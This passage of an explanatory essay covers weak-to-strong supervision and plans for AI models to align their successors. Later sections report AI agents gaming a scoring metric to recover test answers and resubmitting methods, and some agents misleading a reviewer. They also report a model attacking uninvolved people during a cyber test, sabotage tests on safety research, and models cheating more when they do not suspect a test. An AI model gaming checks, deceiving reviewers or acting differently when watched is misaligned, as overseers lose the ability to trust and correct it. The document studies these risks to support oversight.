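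Another result suggests that a student's activations may contain better answers than its outputs. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the large model's activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for a large model finetuned on ground truth. When they first finetuned the large model on weak labels, the classifier reached 78%, noticeably higher than the student's own answers. Finetuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. But training the classifier required ground truth, which isn't available above human level.

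Burns and colleagues proposed a check with human supervisors, in which third-grade children would label examples for the strongest available models. Adults could still grade the results, and the children's mistakes would be human ones. The models would have seen adult-level answers in pretraining, so the check would test the first difference but not the second.

### Where a chain runs out of human answers

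A hypothetical chain of models looks for security flaws in computer programs. A typical human reviewer finds 60% of the flaws, and the best specialists find 80%. The typical reviewer labels examples for $M_1$, which finds 70%. $M_1$ then supervises $M_2$, which finds 85%, and $M_2$ supervises $M_3$.

In the first step, the student becomes more capable than its supervisor, but specialists can still check its work, and its pretraining data contain plenty of writing by specialists. The second step is the first to lack both human examples at the level the student is supposed to reach and complete ground truth. People can confirm a flaw that $M_2$ reports if it demonstrates an attack that exploits the flaw, but when $M_2$ labels a program safe, no specialist can be sure that it hasn't missed something. In the third step, $M_3$ trains on these safety verdicts, and only the two models are available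 to check them.

Imitation is the main danger in the first step and missing examples are the main danger in later steps, but the two can combine. If $M_1$ has learned to answer like the reviewer, its labels contain the reviewer's typical mistakes. $M_2$ can also predict how reviewers judge answers, so it can learn the same pattern of mistakes from $M_1$'s labels and repeat it in the labels it produces for the next model.

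The developer would have trouble noticing this. Calculating PGR requires the student's true score and a ceiling from training on ground truth, and neither is available above human level. The developer also can't use true scores to decide when to stop training or how many labels to use. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for signs that can be checked without knowing the correct answers, such as whether the student's answers are consistent with one another. That would catch a student that contradicts itself but miss one that faithfully imitates a consistent person.

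### Demski's ceiling and copying arguments

Demski argues that weak-to-strong training may stop working at about the level of the best material in the pretraining data. Demski starts from the usual explanation of why the training works, which is that the weak labels point the student toward something it has already seen. If so, the student can't get much better than the best thing it has seen, which in many fields means the best human work. The training should also fail on kinds of problems that the pretraining data don't cover.

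Demski allows that weak labels might still bring out superhuman answers. Language models can usefully answer questions that nobody has asked before, so their design must give them some ability to generalize beyond their data. Superhuman answers that came from this ability would depend on how the network itself tends to generalize rather than on patterns learned from people.

Intermediate models don't remove this ceiling. If all the models in a chain learned from the same human writing, the last one has no better knowledge to draw on than it would under direct supervision. Another source of knowledge could raise the ceiling, such as training on tasks that a computer can score. Models can already exceed people on such tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which a model has to make a small training program run faster without breaking it. Claude Mythos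 Preview made the program about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. So human writing no longer limits what models can do, at least where a program can measure success. The chain experiments did not test whether weak labels can bring out such abilities on tasks without automatic scoring.

Demski also argues that a strong enough student with enough labels should eventually learn to predict its teacher exactly, errors included, but that this takes a surprisingly large advantage in ability. Suppose a weak model assigns 50% probability to a coin always landing heads and 50% to it always landing tails. If it draws each label separately, the labels look like the flips of a fair coin. A somewhat stronger model may include both of these hypotheses and several others, but not the hypothesis that the coin is fair, in which case it can't reproduce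 the labels. Demski compares copying a teacher to running old video games, which run faithfully only on computers much more powerful than the original consoles.

A commenter objected that the example is unfair to the student, because the teacher believes the result is either all heads or all tails, never a mixture. But a weak supervisor labels many examples separately, so its labels can follow a pattern that matches none of its beliefs.

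On this argument, intermediate models do help. If copying takes a large advantage, short steps keep each student too close to its teacher to copy it fully. There are three reasons not to rely on that:

- With enough labels, even a modest advantage may suffice, so the number of labels has to stay limited at every step.
- A student can copy a person without a large advantage, because it has practiced predicting people throughout pretraining. No choice of intermediate sizes changes that for the first step.
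- Pretraining data now include text by AI models. Demski points out that if a student has already read a lot of its teacher's output, mimicry becomes easy for it. A developer could reduce this problem by removing earlier models' output from the pretraining data.

Demski also proposes a partial remedy, which is to treat each weak label as limited evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose the student initially gives odds of 1 to 100 that "always capture when possible" is a good rule in chess, and the teacher's labels keep supporting it. If every label doubles the odds, ten labels raise them to about 10 to 1 in favor. Demski would make the influence of successive labels shrink so that their total stays below a fixed limit. For example, if the first label multiplies the odds by 2, the second by $2^{1/2}$, the third by $2^{1/4}$ and so on, then any number of labels multiplies them by less than

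$$2^{\,1+\frac12+\frac14+\cdots} = 2^2 = 4$$

The student's odds never rise above 1 to 25. But the limit also applies to good advice, so a designer has to decide in advance how much to trust the teacher. Demski admits that the formal details are rushed and doesn't think the proposal makes superhuman performance more likely.

### Automated researchers and weak supervision

The studies closest to real use come from Anthropic. In one, the contest published in April 2026, AI agents raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. Wen and colleagues used nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The agents designed their own methods, shared findings and received a PGR for each set of predictions they submitted. They worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

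One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies partly on consistency. It shows the student each pair of responses in both orders. If the student gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, it should still give A 70% when A comes second. The method adjusts the student to make its answers consistent and confident. This part needs no correct labels, so in principle it could work on tasks beyond human ability.

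But ground truth guided the search, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and kept the methods with the highest scores. One agent worked out individual test answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR went up. A developer supervising a model beyond human level would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and then rely on it for tasks without them.

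Such methods vary in how well they transfer. Anthropic reports that the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. This second method depended heavily on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain of half a point was within the noise, but this is weak evidence against the whole approach. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may still work at that scale.

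Each of these experiments tests a single step, with one supervisor and one student, and nobody used the improved student to teach a larger model. A chain with a PGR of 0.97 at every step would lose little performance, but the agents' result doesn't show that a second step would go as well. The supervisor in that step would be a student trained by a weaker model instead of one trained on ground truth.

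### Ten alignment failures and a stronger model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) studied unwanted behavior rather than weak labels. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

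Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

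The best methods scored between 26% for flattery and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success). They also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For deception, the method the agents developed on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters still worked on one 4.5 times as large. Across all ten failures, the larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the originals.

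In this transfer, the researchers applied the same training method to the larger model from scratch. The smaller model did not supervise the larger one, as it would in a supervision chain. The result is still relevant, because any plan that develops methods on small models depends on those methods also working on larger ones. But it doesn't tell us whether a larger model would inherit a smaller one's errors.

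A second experiment came closer to weak supervision. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets.

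That is an impressive result for so little data, but three things limit how far it generalizes. The two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index. The early version had already received some training with alignment data. And the 65% is the best of many attempts, so noise inflates it, and it was measured with the same test that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, an automated audit called Petri that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations. Anthropic adds that Petri is only a proxy for behavior in real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvement would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning.

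### Plans for one AI generation to align the next

These studies belong to a broader plan in which each generation of AI helps to align its successor. In an early version from 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team planned to align a model that could then do alignment research. Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI committed 20% of its secured computing power to the effort. Leike and Kirchner both worked on OpenAI's 2023 experiments and later on the April study at Anthropic.

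Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would "unlock bootstrapping" on problems that have no clear score. Developers could use it to train AI models that do research to judge vague tasks, such as how to plan a research project. Those models could then help with alignment problems that no benchmark measures. In August, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

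An AI researcher does much more than pass on labels. Sonnet 5 designed training data, tested it, looked at the results and changed its approach. These differences affect both of Demski's arguments, because Opus 4.8 had no large collection of Sonnet 5's answers to copy, and an AI researcher can learn things from experiments that aren't in any model's pretraining data.

The tradeoff is that the plan depends on the quality of its tests. A label teacher that wrongly approves one unsafe program gives its student one bad example among thousands, but an AI researcher that builds a faulty test for unsafe programs may choose the wrong training method for the whole next generation, and every later score on that test will look fine. People built or selected the tests in both Anthropic studies. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and suggest training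 a model on past generations to forecast which failures the next generation will have.

They also expect the work to slow down. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and each attempt would then take much longer. Capability could keep improving faster than alignment because feedback on capability is easier to get. Anthropic's June essay describes a possible result, in which rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

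### What to verify before a model supervises its successor

A supervisor has to act on what it knows, as well as score well on questions with known answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. A test of its labels would not have detected this problem, and neither would the deception score from the chain experiments, which measures lost correct answers rather than conduct.

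The developer therefore needs to watch the model doing the actual job. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) observe models in simulations where they work as research assistants inside an AI company and have opportunities to sabotage safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is concerned that a misaligned model doing safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect, a concern that also applies to a chain of models.

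A few dozen simulated research projects can't rule out rare sabotage, even if the model doesn't try to game the tests. If a model shows no sabotage in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of sabotage is about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 50 bad labels in a training set of 50,000.

The developer also has to check how honestly the model reports its own work. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered their agents, to check the records of all 1,601 methods the agents proposed, and found cheating in 39. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer. The agents often wrote their intentions in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't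 trying hard to avoid detection.

Future checks may not have that advantage. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic found that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this influenced a substantive choice, in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

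A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on by taking a shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured the behavior of AI agents. Testing it only with that line would therefore have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold. The line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work.

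Before letting a model train its successor, developers could run every check with and without signs of a test. A large difference in the results would be a good reason not to let the model do the training. A small difference would be less informative, because the model might have suspected a test both times.
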